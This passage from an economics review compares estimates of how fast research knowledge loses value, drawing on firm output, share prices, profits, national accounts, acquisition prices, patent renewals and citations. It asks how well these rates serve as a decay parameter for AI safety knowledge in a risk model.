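| Period | Elasticity of output | Depreciation rate from output | Relative market value of a dollar of research capital | Depreciation rate from market value |
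|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | 0.050 | −11.1 percent | 0.53 | 25.4 percent |
| 1979–1983 | 0.089 | −1.4 percent | 0.60 | 23.6 percent |
| 1984–1988 | 0.092 | −9.7 percent | 0.39 | 34.5 percent |
| 1989–1993 | 0.132 | −6.5 percent | 0.38 | 34.5 percent |
| 1994–1998 | 0.151 | −7.8 percent | 0.55 | 26.2 percent |
| 1999–2003 | 0.186 | −4.1 percent | 0.79 | 17.9 percent |
| All years | 0.102 | −6.0 percent | 0.50 | 27.5 percent |

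Taken literally, the output results mean that old research gained about 6 percent in value each year without any new spending, while the market-value results mean that it lost more than a quarter of its value each year. Hall puts the market-value depreciation rates at 20 to 40 percent, depending on the period. An earlier draft, *R&D, Productivity, and Market Value* (Hall 2006), gave a range of 20 to 50 percent.

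Her standard error for the overall market-value rate is 1.2 percentage points, but this greatly understates the uncertainty. Replacing the market-value equation with a common linear approximation raised the overall rate from 27.5 to 40.6 percent. She preferred the lower figure because the approximation is poor for firms with a lot of research capital.

Some of the differences between industries in the market-value rates are plausible. For pharmaceuticals and medical instruments, where patents keep competitors out and products sell for a long time, the rate was about 15 percent. For computers and scientific instruments it was about 31 percent, and it approached 50 percent in the mid-1980s, when personal computers were driving older computer firms out of business. Other results are hard to believe. In miscellaneous manufacturing, the rate fell from 90 percent in 1984–1988 to 4 percent in 1999–2003.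 Hall concluded that share prices can show roughly which industries have faster depreciation, but that the estimates are probably too imprecise to calculate an industry's return on research.

### Why the two methods disagree

Hall's main explanation for the negative rates is that firms were investing ahead of demand. In the 1970s and early 1980s they may have expected research to become more productive, and built up research capital that contributed little to current sales. A calculation that assumes this capital was already earning a normal return would then give too low a depreciation rate. The elasticity later rose from 0.050 to 0.186, so such expectations would have been right. But the implied depreciation rate was still negative in 1999–2003, when research was at its most productive.

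Some of the negative rates are probably artifacts of the equation. In miscellaneous manufacturing, the data for 1989–1993 implied that research capital cost firms 123.5 percent a year. A cost that high should mean that investors required an enormous return or that research lost its value very quickly, but the calculation gave a depreciation rate of −5.2 percent. The bottom of the elasticity table above shows the same pattern, with very productive research yielding a slightly negative rate. As the elasticity rises, the implied rate approaches the growth rate of research spending with a minus sign in front, which for this sector was −5.9 percent a year.

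The early results have the opposite problem. In 1974–1978, median growth in research spending was 3.0 percent a year and the median depreciation rate was −11.1 percent. For a firm with both values, the formula R/(g + d) gives a negative stock of knowledge, which is impossible. Hall lists other possible causes of the negative rates, such as errors in the price indexes and in the measured productivity of research. A higher depreciation rate for ordinary capital would also raise the implied cost of research capital, but she found that it would not close the gap between the two costs. The negative rates are therefore poor evidence that old research gains value, or even that it lasts.

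The market-value rates have different weaknesses, most of which make depreciation look too fast. Hall notes that errors in measuring research capital would bias b towards zero, and that research may be riskier than ordinary investment, which would also lower its price. If these two problems account for half of the gap between the estimated b of 0.5 and the expected value of 1, then without them b would be about 0.75 and the depreciation rate about 19 percent instead of 27.5 percent.

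Share prices also reflect expectations about the future. When Hall separated unexpected increases in research spending from the existing stock, an unexpected dollar was associated with about eight times as much market value as a dollar of older research capital. This is probably because firms raise their research budgets when they expect higher profits, and investors bid up the shares for the same reason, not because new research is worth eight times what it costs. A fall in b may therefore mean that investors have become pessimistic about an industry, even if its old research is as useful as before.

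Both methods also assume that firms can adjust their research quickly. In practice they have to find scientists and set up projects, so a firm may earn unusually high returns for years before it has expanded its research to match the opportunity. Hall thinks these adjustment costs may explain why research was both highly valued and increasingly productive in some periods. The two periods with the highest depreciation rates from output, 1979–1983 and 1999–2003, have the two lowest rates from market value. If changes in the true depreciation rate were the main influence on both sets of results, the two rates should rise and fall together.

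The output method and the share-price method both assume that firms choose research for their own profit, and both use money that the firm itself receives or is expected to receive, which copying can reduce. A modeler of safety knowledge therefore cannot treat the gap between their results as the effect of copying, as would be possible if the output method measured social value and share prices measured private value.

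The loss a firm suffers when competitors copy its research shows up more in some industries' output data than in others'. *R&D and Productivity* (Griliches 1998) compares computers with pharmaceuticals. Competition in the computer industry pushes down prices, but a good price index corrects for this, so measured output need not fall and knowledge seems to depreciate slowly. A pharmaceutical company that loses its patent may keep its price high and sell less. Its sales then fall even after adjustment for inflation, and an economist would record this as depreciation although other companies now use the same knowledge. Griliches thought that most firm-level data were closer to the pharmaceutical case, and often a mixture of the two.

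### Estimates from models of firms' costs

Some economists estimate the depreciation rate as part of a larger model of a firm's decisions. They distinguish inputs that a firm can change quickly, such as materials, from those it can change only slowly, including research capital. In the model's cost equation, having more research capital lowers the firm's costs, but changing that capital quickly adds to them. The economists assume that managers choose inputs to maximize the value of all future profits, given the prices and demand they expect.

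The depreciation rate matters in this model because a firm will invest in short-lived knowledge only if the knowledge saves a lot of money each year. Hall and colleagues show that once growth and adjustment have stopped, the yearly benefit of a dollar of research capital equals the required return plus depreciation, minus inflation. If the benefit is 30 cents, the required return is 10 percent and inflation is 2 percent, depreciation must be 22 percent.

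This approach has an advantage over Hall's calculations because it does not assume that firms always have the ideal amount of research capital. But the economist must specify the form of the cost equation, which inputs adjust slowly, and how managers form their expectations. Hall and colleagues add that such models usually leave out technical progress from other sources, because its effect is hard to separate from that of the research stock. If other progress reduces a firm's costs, economists using the model may attribute the savings to the firm's research and overestimate the depreciation rate needed to explain them.

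Among the studies that Hall and colleagues review, Bernstein and Mamuneas (2006) estimated depreciation rates from 18 percent for chemicals to 29 percent for electrical products. Hall's market-value method ranked the two industries the same way and gave a similar rate for chemicals, 19 percent, but a higher one for electrical equipment, 36 percent. These results give some support to the view that private value usually fades faster than 15 percent a year, and Li and Hall say recent studies generally reach that conclusion. However, both methods depend on firms expecting a normal return from their research, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

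Another estimate in the same survey is Klette's (1994) figure of 20 percent, which uses a different formula for the knowledge stock:

log K(t) = σ · log K(t−1) + (1 − σ) · log R(t)

This formula multiplies new research by the firm's existing knowledge, so research produces more when the firm already knows a lot. The perpetual inventory method adds the two instead. Multiplying seems more realistic for research that builds on earlier findings, but it also means that a single year with no research reduces the knowledge stock to zero, however much the firm knew before. A depreciation rate estimated with this formula would therefore mean something quite different in a risk model that adds new safety knowledge to old. Griliches also observed that models in which research builds on past knowledge leave no clear role for a separate depreciation rate.

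### Public research and benefits to others

Evidence on social value has to come from the effects of research on other firms, whole industries or the public, and these effects usually take longer to appear.

Hall and colleagues collected estimates of the delay between research and its effects. In Ducharme and Mohnen (1996), a firm's or industry's own research had its clearest effect on productivity after 5 to 6 years, while research done by others took 7 to 11 years. Adams (1990) found that much longer lags fitted best, with 20 years for an industry's own research and 10 to 30 years for the benefits of basic research and science. Seldon (1987) got the best fit for the forest products industry with a lag of only two years for both public and private research.

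Research that takes a long time to have an effect can still depreciate quickly. It might have no effect for 20 years and then become obsolete within five. Still, the long lags are hard to reconcile with the usual way of calculating a research stock, in which depreciation starts as soon as the money is spent. At 15 percent a year, only about 4 percent of the original value would remain after 20 years, which is when Adams found the strongest effect. At 5 percent, about 36 percent would remain. If his estimate is roughly right, applying the conventional 15 percent rate to basic research would write off most of it before it became useful.

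His estimate may be wrong, however. Research spending and productivity both tend to rise over long periods, as do many other things that affect productivity, so a good fit at 20 years does not prove a 20-year effect. Hall and colleagues also warn that economists can hardly separate the effects of research from those of other changes when they only have data for a whole economy.

Many studies report lower returns from publicly funded research than from private research. This could be because public research loses value quickly, but Hall and colleagues give several other explanations. Governments pay for research in areas such as defence and health, where output is hard to measure, and they often support riskier projects. Public research may also encourage private firms to do more research themselves, a benefit that a direct comparison misses. Basic research generally appears to earn higher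 returns than applied research, although the difference may compensate for the risk of waiting longer for results.

Social value can also decline. Griliches gives the examples of knowing how to make carbon copies and build ships. The methods still work, but they became less valuable to society as demand for the products fell. Some of the knowledge also became harder to recover, because people stopped using it and those who understood it retired or died. Griliches left forgetting out of his 1979 account, but here he includes it as a cause of social depreciation. He sees no reason for such losses to occur at the constant yearly rate that economists normally assume, except perhaps as an average over many kinds of knowledge.

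## Estimates from profits, and the industry rates in national accounts

Firms do research to raise their profits, so economists have also tried to infer the depreciation rate from how long the extra profits last. This work has produced separate rates for software, drugs and other industries, and government statisticians have drawn on it to choose official rates. The software rate measures how quickly research stops earning money for its owner, so it may be a poor decay parameter for a model of AI safety knowledge.

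### Amortization models

To amortize a cost is to spread it over the years in which it brings in money. Lev and Sougiannis applied this idea to research in *The Capitalization, Amortization, and Value-relevance of R&D* (1996). The method starts with an equation for a firm's earnings:

E(t) = a₀R(t) + a₁R(t−1) + a₂R(t−2) + … + other influences

R is research spending, and each coefficient a is the extra profit this year from a dollar of research done a given number of years ago. The economist estimates the coefficients by regression and treats them as the profits a dollar of research earns in each year after it is spent. Suppose a dollar of research adds 50 cents to profits in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 cents in the next four. It earns a third of its $1.50 total in the first year, so the economist writes off a third of the research in that year.

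According to Mead, Lev and Sougiannis found an average depreciation rate of 15 percent a year for 825 US firms between 1975 and 1991. Ballester, Garcia-Ayuso and Livnat (2003), in *The Economic Value of the R&D Intangible Asset*, found a rate of 12 percent for 652 firms from 1985 to 2001. Scientific instruments had the highest rate in the earlier study, at 20 percent. In the later study, their rate was 14 percent, and transportation equipment had the highest, at 17 percent.

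Mead objects that Lev and Sougiannis assumed a particular link between the write-off and earnings, and that they treated operating income (the profit from a firm's ordinary business) as a good measure of what research contributes. Operating income also rises when demand is strong or materials become cheaper. Steady research budgets are a problem for this method too.

A risk model needs the rate at which the yearly benefit of research declines, because a hazard rate depends on how well safety knowledge protects now. These depreciation rates measure how fast the research loses value, which matches the decline in the yearly benefit only if that benefit shrinks by a constant percentage. Suppose a dollar of research adds 30 cents a year to profits for five years and then nothing. An economist who writes off a fifth of the original cost each year records an 80 percent loss of value after four years,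 yet the research earns as much in the fifth year as in the first.

### Li and Hall's model of research budgets

Li and Hall instead looked for the depreciation rate that best explains how much firms spent on research. The published version, *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (2020), uses US government data from 1987 to 2007. The detailed results below come from their 2016 and 2018 drafts.

They assume that a year's research raises the firm's profit, as a share of sales, by

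I(R) = m(1 − e^(−R/θ))

Here m is the most that research can add, and θ sets how much spending it takes to approach that maximum. Spending θ achieves 63 percent of the maximum and spending 2θ achieves 86 percent, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

The extra profit begins after a lag of L years and then shrinks at the depreciation rate d. Meanwhile the firm's sales, q, grow at a rate g, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate r. Adding up all the discounted profits and subtracting the cost of the research gives

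V = q · I(R) · M − R, where M = (1 + g)^L / [(1 + r)^(L−1) · (r + d − g + gd)]

The multiplier M converts the initial increase in yearly profit into a total value. It is smaller when d is larger, because the profits fade sooner. The firm chooses R to make V as large as possible, which means spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

q · M · (m/θ) · e^(−R/θ) = 1

Li and Hall took sales and research spending from the data and set the lag at two years. They set both r and m at 8.9 percent, the average return on all assets of US non-financial corporations in the period. They also assumed that θ grows as fast as research spending. This left two unknowns, d and the starting value of θ, and they chose the pair that came closest to satisfying the equation in all the years.

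A single year's figures are not enough to separate the depreciation rate from θ. Take a firm with sales of 1,000 that grow by 5 percent a year, and a research budget of 50. That budget is the best choice if depreciation is 15 percent and θ is about 405, so that the research initially adds 1.0 percent of sales to profit. It is also the best choice if depreciation is 40 percent and θ is about 136, so that the research initially adds 2.7 percent of sales but the gain fades much faster. If sales and research both keep growing at 5 percent, both pairs of values fit every later year too. The estimate therefore depends on how research and sales depart from steady growth at a shared rate, and each industry has only 21 yearly observations.

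### Rates by industry

In their 2016 draft, Li and Hall applied the model to government figures for whole industries and to the average publicly traded firm in each industry. The half-lives below use the rates for whole industries.

| Industry | Depreciation rate, whole industry | Standard error, in percentage points | Half-life | Depreciation rate, average listed firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30.8 percent | 0.5 | 1.9 years | 35.0 percent |
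| Computers | 36.3 percent | 3.8 | 1.5 years | 53.5 percent |
| Semiconductors | 22.6 percent | 3.7 | 2.7 years | 29.3 percent |
| Drugs | 11.2 percent | 4.8 | 5.8 years | 15.1 percent |
| Communication equipment | 19.2 percent | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 30.8 percent |
| Computer system design | 48.9 percent | 7.9 | 1.0 years | 31.4 percent |
| Instruments | 32.9 percent | 7.4 | 1.7 years | 47.2 percent |
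| Scientific research services | 29.5 percent | 2.6 | 2.0 years | 32.6 percent |
| Aerospace | 33.9 percent | 6.5 | 1.7 years | 88.0 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3 percent | 2.9 | 0.5 years | 56.0 percent |

The order of the first four industries is plausible, and Li and Hall explain it largely by differences in competition. Patents and other barriers protect drug companies from rivals, while computers have become more like commodities with short product lives. They attribute the low rate for communication equipment to a few US firms that kept earning relatively high profits.

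In eight of the ten industries, the depreciation rate is lower for the whole industry than for the average listed firm. Li and Hall suggest this may be because one firm's research continues to benefit others in the industry, as Mead expected. But the two datasets also cover different businesses. Hardware companies do most software research, so data on listed software firms omit most of it.

Other methods give quite different rates for some of these industries. For drugs, Li and Hall list estimates of 41 percent from market values (Warusawitharana 2010) and 88 to 100 percent from output (Knott and colleagues 2003). Warusawitharana's 37 percent for software is much closer to Li and Hall's figure.

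Li and Hall also let the rates vary over time. They fitted the model to five years of data, then moved forward two years and refitted it, which gave nine estimates for each industry. Each estimate uses five observations to find two unknowns, so small changes between them mean little. The software rate fell between the early or mid-1990s and the early 2000s, which they attribute to the stable platform that Intel processors and Microsoft Windows gave developers. The semiconductor rate fell after 2000, when progress in microprocessors slowed. The rate for drugs also declined gradually, while average US approvals of new drugs fell from 31 a year in the 1990s to 24 in the following decade. For scientific research services, where biotechnology firms do most of the research, the rate was higher and did not decline.

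If these explanations are right, the depreciation rate depends partly on the pace of innovation, and old research keeps its value longer when new research arrives slowly.

### How far the rates move

The next table shows what happens when Li and Hall change one assumption or the statistical method. The last two rows come from the 2018 draft.

| Version of the model | Software | Computers | Semiconductors | Drugs |
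|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 30.8 percent | 36.3 percent | 22.6 percent | 11.2 percent |
| No lag before profits begin | 28.8 percent | 42.8 percent | 25.1 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Required return follows the Treasury bill rate | 32.3 percent | 36.0 percent | 23.1 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Growth of θ estimated from the data | 30.8 percent | 35.4 percent | 20.6 percent | 6.7 percent |
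| Correction for shocks that affect both sales and research | 33.5 percent | 27.8 percent | 31.3 percent | 14.5 percent |

The last row corrects for surges in demand, which can raise sales and research budgets in the same year and could therefore distort the estimated depreciation rates. Li and Hall estimated the equation again with the help of figures from earlier years, which a new surge cannot have affected. The correction reverses the order of computers and semiconductors, and cuts the rate for motor vehicles from 73.3 to 33.1 percent and the rate for computer system design from 48.9 to 25.1 percent.

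The assumed return matters much more in some industries. US car makers had negative returns during the period, and the US Department of Commerce estimated profit margins in aerospace at around 1 percent. When Li and Hall assumed a return of 1 percent instead of 8.9 percent, the estimated depreciation rate fell from 73.3 to 11.9 percent for motor vehicles and from 33.9 to 6.3 percent for aerospace. At the higher return, the model attributes low profits to research losing its value quickly. Assuming that research never earned much lowers the rate, because its profits must then last longer to justify the spending. The estimates for software, semiconductors, communication equipment and drugs are much less sensitive to this assumption.

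Some results also differ between drafts, or within the same draft, for no obvious reason. The rate for Japanese transportation equipment was 20.2 percent in the 2016 draft and 50.0 percent in the 2018 draft, although both used the same years, lag and return. For software, the 2018 draft gives 30.8 percent in its main table and 40.0 percent in its sensitivity tests, under the same stated assumptions. The standard error of 0.5 percentage points for software therefore greatly understates the uncertainty. In the 2016 draft, Li and Hall acknowledge that no direct measurement can verify any estimate of research depreciation.

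### How statisticians chose official rates

National statisticians have to choose a depreciation rate even when economists disagree about it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated research capital in separate experimental accounts. The 2006 edition used a rate of 15 percent for all research in its main case, and Mead then reviewed the evidence to find rates for individual industries.

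Mead began with six studies of business research as a whole, whose rates ranged from 12 to 29 percent, and gave little weight to the three highest. Pakes and Schankerman's rate of 25 percent relied on European patents from the 1930s. Huang and Diewert (2007) found 29 percent but called their results preliminary. Bernstein and Mamuneas (2004) found 25 percent for US manufacturing, which was higher than the rates from firm-level studies. Mead distrusted this result because he expected research to lose value more slowly in an industry than in a single firm.

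The remaining three studies gave 12, 12 and 15 percent. Mead nevertheless concluded that the evidence supported a range of 15 to 20 percent and was consistent with the conventional 15 percent.

For individual industries, he set aside Hall's output rates as unreasonably low and her share-price rates as unreasonably high. He then took the midpoint of the other estimates for each industry and scaled the midpoints down so that they centred more closely on 15 percent. In transportation equipment, for example, the estimates ran from 14 to 27 percent, with a midpoint of 20.5, and he selected 18. The procedure doesn't explain every choice. For chemicals, the estimates ran from 1 to 18 percent, with a midpoint of 9.5, but he selected 11.

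| Research by | Rate in the 2007 experimental accounts |
|---|---|
| Transportation equipment firms | 18 percent |
| Computer and electronics firms | 16.5 percent |
| Chemical firms | 11 percent |
| All other firms | 15 percent |
| Government and non-profit institutions | 15 percent |

Mead centred the rates on 15 percent, so they are not independent evidence for that figure, but they do reflect his judgment about which industries' research depreciates faster. Software had no rate of its own. Because the studies covered only businesses, he also assumed 15 percent for government and non-profit research, which he argued was more often basic and so likely to last longer. A few years later, Li (2011) still called measuring research depreciation an unresolved problem and wrote that the results of different methods "cannot easily be reconciled."

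BEA began counting research by businesses and government as investment in the main US national accounts in 2013, according to its *Innovation Account*. Li and Hall write that BEA adds research spending to the knowledge stock without a lag, and that it includes failed projects because they also produce useful knowledge. A stock of safety knowledge could reasonably include failures too, since a company that knows a safety method does not work can avoid relying on it.

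The Bureau's rates for software itself apply to programs that firms buy or write for their own use, while Li and Hall's software rate applies to research by the software industry. In an older explanation, the Bureau said it gave software the default treatment for assets without data because nobody had studied how software depreciates.

Elsewhere, statisticians often use service lives, the number of years research remains in use. Li and Hall report that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, recommends a service life of ten years when a country has no better information. They equate this with a depreciation rate of roughly 20 percent and note that many wealthy countries use rates close to that or to the traditional 15 percent.

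The UK's Office for National Statistics surveyed 1,701 firms in 2011 and 2012. About 43 percent responded, and the median service life they reported was six years. But answers for the same company differed by 3.9 years on average when the same person answered twice, and by 4.5 years when two different people answered. A similar US survey in 2010 had a response rate of only 2.1 percent, and most of those who replied could not answer the questions about service lives correctly.

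The same service life can also give different depreciation rates, depending on how it is converted. Li and Hall convert ten years to 20 percent, which amounts to dividing 2 by the service life. The same formula would convert six years to 33 percent. Writing off the research in equal amounts over six years removes about 17 percent of its original value each year. The UK office eventually adopted a rate of 16 percent for all industries.

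### Prices paid for whole companies

Research rarely has a resale price, so Ewens, Peters and Wang (2019), in *Acquisition Prices and the Measurement of Intangible Capital*, used the records of 1,521 company acquisitions to estimate how fast it loses value. After a purchase, accountants divide the price among the acquired assets. Some goes to identifiable intangible assets, such as patents, and some to goodwill, the part of the price they cannot assign to any particular asset. Ewens and colleagues added these two amounts to get a market price for all the company's intangible assets.

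They then calculated two stocks of intangible capital from the company's past spending, one of research and one of organizational capital, meaning lasting improvements in how a business works. Firms do not report spending on organizational capital separately, so Ewens and colleagues treated a fraction of selling and administrative costs as investment in it. They looked for the depreciation rate and the fraction that brought the calculated stocks closest to the acquisition prices. A depreciation rate of 32 percent for research and a fraction of 28 percent fit best.

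The 32 percent rate is close to Li and Hall's figure for software, although it is an average across industries. It also depends on details of the method. Another draft of *Acquisition Prices and the Measurement of Intangible Capital* used a similar number of acquisitions and gave 24 percent. The half-life is 1.8 years at 32 percent and 2.5 years at 24 percent.

This method has the advantage of using prices that buyers actually paid. *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices* (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2025) points out that accounting standards keep knowledge a company created itself off its balance sheet, so researchers have to estimate its value. However, *Value internally generated intangible capital* objects that such prices come from a limited set of cases. Companies that get bought may have unusually promising research, or may be selling because their research has failed. Goodwill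 can also include the buyer's expected savings from combining the two businesses, or overpayment. And a buyer pays for what the knowledge will earn under its ownership, so the price is another estimate of private value.

### Software as a proxy for AI work

The software rate is a reasonable starting point because AI developers write software, hire software engineers and replace their products often. Estimates for software also agree with each other more closely than those for most industries. Li and Hall's main results range from 31 to 35 percent, and Warusawitharana's figure is 37 percent. At a rate of 31 percent, 33 percent of today's safety knowledge would remain useful after three years, compared with 61 percent at the conventional rate.

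The software rate is a flawed guide to the decay of safety knowledge because Li and Hall define depreciation as a decline in the profit that a firm can keep for itself. Their definition leaves out benefits to others that continue after the profit has gone. If an AI company publishes a better test for dangerous behaviour and every competitor adopts it, the test's private value may fall to zero while its effect on safety grows, because more AI systems undergo it.

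Li and Hall also cite Li (2015), who found that market leaders in every US high-tech industry she studied had lower research depreciation rates than their followers. Li and Hall attribute this to the leaders' stronger competitive position. A modeler has no reason to think safety knowledge decays more slowly at a company with a larger market share.

Li and Hall's model has a single depreciation rate, so it cannot show how much of the software rate comes from copying and how much from obsolescence. If each removed the same percentage of value a year, obsolescence alone would remove about 17 percent a year.

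The software rate cannot serve as an upper limit either. Patents, established customers and weak competition can keep old research profitable for years, as in communication equipment, but they do not prevent transfer loss when AI systems become more capable.

The pace of change also complicates policy comparisons. Li and Hall, whose data end in 2007, link the falling software rate to a more stable technical environment. AI development may be much faster, which would suggest a higher rate, but a pause would slow it. If a company's AI systems did not change during a one-year pause, it would still lose nearly a third of its older safety knowledge in a model with a fixed 31 percent rate, but none in Gan's version with transfer loss.

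Some safety work may resemble organizational capital more than software research. Companies need procedures for testing models, reporting accidents and deciding when to stop a release, and these remain just as useful when a competitor succeeds. Li and Hall report that organizational capital generally depreciates much more slowly than research, and infer that competition is not the main cause of its decline. The depreciation rate of software research is therefore a poor guide to how fast these procedures decay, which depends more on whether staff remember and follow them.

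## Estimates from patent renewals and citations

Patents give economists two more ways to study how fast research loses value. In many countries a patent's owner must pay a yearly fee to keep it in force, so the date the owner stops paying shows when protection was no longer worth the fee. Patents also cite earlier patents, which shows how long inventors keep building on old knowledge. Renewals, like profits and share prices, reflect private value. Citations are more relevant to a risk model, because copying by a rival can reduce an invention's private value without stopping later inventors from using it.

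### What a lapsed patent reveals

The renewal method assumes that an owner pays the renewal fee as long as the patent will bring in at least that much during the year. Fees rise as a patent ages and its revenue usually falls, so for most patents the fee eventually exceeds the year's revenue.

Suppose the renewal fee starts at 100 and rises by 10 percent a year. One patent initially earns 900 a year, and its revenue falls by 25 percent annually. Another initially earns 300 a year, and its revenue falls by 10 percent annually.

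| Age of patent | Fee | Revenue, falling 25 percent a year | Revenue, falling 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 300 |
| 2 | 121 | 506 | 243 |
| 4 | 146 | 285 | 197 |
| 5 | 161 | 214 | 177 |
| 6 | 177 | 160 | 159 |

Both owners stop paying renewal fees when their patents are six years old, so an economist cannot work out the depreciation rate from that age alone. The economist would also need each patent's initial revenue, which patent offices do not record.

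A different fee schedule would distinguish the two patents. If the fee rose by 25 percent a year, the patent with fast-falling revenue would lapse at age five and the other at age four, because steeper fees shorten a patent's life more when its revenue is falling slowly.

Pakes and Schankerman used differences between countries' fees in this way. They assumed that revenue falls at the same rate for every patent, and that initial revenues follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patents earn far more than the rest. The share of patents still in force at age t is then

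P(t) = c · e^(−μ(g + d)t)

where g is the growth rate of the fee, d is the rate at which revenue falls, and c is a constant for each country. The exponent μ describes how unequal the initial revenues are, and a lower value means more inequality. Records from a single country reveal only the product μ(g + d). With several countries, an economist can see how much faster patents lapse where fees rise faster, which gives μ and then d.

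Patent renewal records show the share of patents of each age that owners renewed between 1930 and 1939. Renewal fees grew by 8.5 percent a year in the Netherlands, 8.9 percent in France, 12.9 percent in the United Kingdom and 14.3 percent in Switzerland. The estimates exclude Germany, where renewals did not fit a Pareto distribution.

The best fit had a μ of 0.57 and a depreciation rate of 25 percent. With these values, the share of patents in force falls by 19.1 percent a year in the Netherlands and 22.4 percent in Switzerland. Dividing this 3.3-point difference by the 5.8-point difference in fee growth gives a μ of 0.57. Dividing 19.1 by 0.57 gives 33.5, and subtracting the Dutch fee growth of 8.5 leaves the depreciation rate of 25 percent. The rates are continuous, so a patent loses about 22 percent of its revenue in a year and half in 2.8 years.

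The 95 percent confidence interval is 18 to 36 percent, and the estimate depends on differences between only four fee schedules. It also requires μ and d to be the same in all four countries. The data narrowly passed a statistical test of this assumption.

Pakes and Schankerman found some support in a survey in which about 35 firms said their applied research became "virtually obsolete" after 8 to 11 years. If this means that 10 percent of the initial revenue is left, revenue falls by 21 to 29 percent a year. If it means 5 or 15 percent, the range widens to 17 to 38 percent. At a depreciation rate of 5 percent, a product that a firm called virtually obsolete after nine years would still be earning 64 percent of its initial revenue.

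Later researchers used records of individual patents and allowed for uncertainty about future revenue, since an owner may renew a patent that earns nothing today because it might become valuable. Their estimates of the depreciation rate vary widely: 11 to 19 percent in Pakes (1986), 2 to 6 percent in Lanjouw (1998), 6 to 11 percent in Deng (2007), and 13 to 27 percent in Bessen (2008). *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) lists these estimates and notes that such studies usually treat the depreciation rate as independent of patent protection, even though patents are meant to slow the loss of profit.

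Renewals reveal little about how fast the most valuable patents lose revenue. With a μ of 0.57, about 27 percent of patents initially earn at least ten times the minimum, and about 2 percent earn at least a thousand times as much. Under the fee schedule in the table, an owner whose patent initially earned a million would pay every fee for 20 years whether its revenue fell by 10 or by 25 percent a year. Li and Hall also criticize the fees as too low to reveal much about the top of the distribution. The 25 percent rate for those patents is therefore extrapolated from patents that owners were willing to drop. If the best inventions last longer than the others, that rate overstates how fast most of the revenue disappears.

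### Asking inventors about revenue

De Rassenfosse and Jaffe avoided this problem by using a 2007 survey of Australian inventors who had applied for patents between 1986 and 2005. The inventors reported how much their invention had earned so far from sales and licences, and the lowest price they would accept for it at the time. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe assumed a profit margin of 30 percent on sales, added up the past and expected earnings, and calculated the share still to come.

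For example, an invention may have earned $300,000 in profit on sales of $1 million, plus $200,000 in licence fees, and its owner would now sell it for $500,000. Its total value is then $1 million, half of which remains. If the invention is nine years old and has lost value at a constant rate, its depreciation rate is about 7 percent a year.

In de Rassenfosse and Jaffe's preferred results, which cover 2,259 inventions and limit the influence of extreme answers, value fell by 8 to 9 percent a year in the first two years and by about 1.5 to 2.3 percent a year after that. The later rate was between 1 and 5 percent across all their versions. *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations*, the published article (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe 2018), gives a range of 2 to 7 percent. Industries differed mainly in the first two years, when inventions in drugs lost 4 to 5 percent of their value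 a year and those in communication equipment lost about 10 percent.

These rates are far below Pakes and Schankerman's 25 percent, perhaps partly because owners overvalue their own inventions. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe calculated that if the reported prices were 50 percent too high, the correct rate would be about 2.6 to 3.7 percent, still at the low end of earlier estimates. But they cannot put an upper limit on the error. If an owner has earned almost nothing from an invention and still hopes for a fortune, this method makes the invention appear to barely depreciate, because almost all of its supposed value lies in the future.

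The survey also shows that knowledge can stay valuable after its patent lapses. About a quarter of the granted patents had lapsed, and owners still valued 54 percent of the inventions in those lapsed patents at more than $100,000 each. When owners decide whether to renew, they compare the fee with the benefit of legal protection. They may keep using an invention but let its patent lapse because competitors can get round it or because customers are loyal anyway.

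Since the patent office had refused some applications, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe could also compare inventions with and without patents. Patented inventions lost value more slowly, by 1 to 2 percentage points a year, but only if the inventor trusted the patent to prevent copying. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe conclude that renewal studies probably understate the depreciation rate for research in general. The comparison still leaves out inventions that firms never tried to patent, such as the Coca-Cola formula, which they say would probably have lost its value much faster if the company had patented it and so disclosed it. Li and Hall add that the tendency to patent varies between industries, so renewals cover some kinds of research much better than others.

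### Citations and the spread of knowledge

A patent must identify earlier patents that limit what it can claim as new. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, treat these citations as evidence that an inventor used earlier knowledge. Citations to a patent first rise, as more inventors learn about it, and later fall, as newer inventions replace it. They describe the pattern with a citation function:

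a(t, s) = p · e^(−ωN) · (1 − e^(−γ(t − s)))

Here a(t, s) measures how useful an idea from year s is to inventors in year t. The first factor, p, is the potency of ideas from year s, meaning how much they helped later inventors before any obsolescence. The middle factor is obsolescence. Each of the N new ideas since year s removes a fraction ω of the old idea's remaining usefulness. The last factor is the chance that an inventor knows about the idea after t − s years, and γ sets how fast knowledge spreads.

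The rise in citations during the first few years identifies γ. Once nearly everyone knows about an idea, any decline in its use must come from obsolescence, so the slope of the later years identifies ω. Potency raises or lowers the whole citation curve for patents from a given year.

Caballero and Jaffe randomly sampled 1 in 100 US patents from 1975 to 1992. The 12,592 sampled patents made 81,777 citations. The cited patents were about 16 years older on average, though the most common gap was about 3 years. For each pair of citing and cited years, Caballero and Jaffe divided the number of citations by the number of sampled patents from the citing year and by the number of patents from the cited year. For example, if 900 sampled patents from 1990 made 450 citations to the 50,000 patents from 1980, the chance that any one of them cited a particular 1980 patent would be 1 in 100,000.

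They found that γ was about 0.7, so an idea takes one to two years on average to reach other inventors. Obsolescence averaged about 7 percent a year over the century, rising from about 3 percent at the beginning to between 10 and 12 percent in 1990. The table applies the formula to these early and late rates, with potency set to 1 and a steady pace of invention.

| Age of idea | Share of inventors who know it | Usefulness at 3 percent obsolescence | Usefulness at 10 percent obsolescence |
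|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 percent | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 years | 88 percent | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 years | 97 percent | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 10 years | 100 percent | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 20 years | 100 percent | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Once an idea is widely known, its usefulness halves in 23 years at the early rate and in 6 to 7 years at the 1990 rates of 10 to 12 percent. Even the 1990 rates are well below most private rates for high-technology industries. Over three years, an old idea keeps 70 to 74 percent of its usefulness at the 1990 rates, compared with 33 percent of its private value at the software rate.

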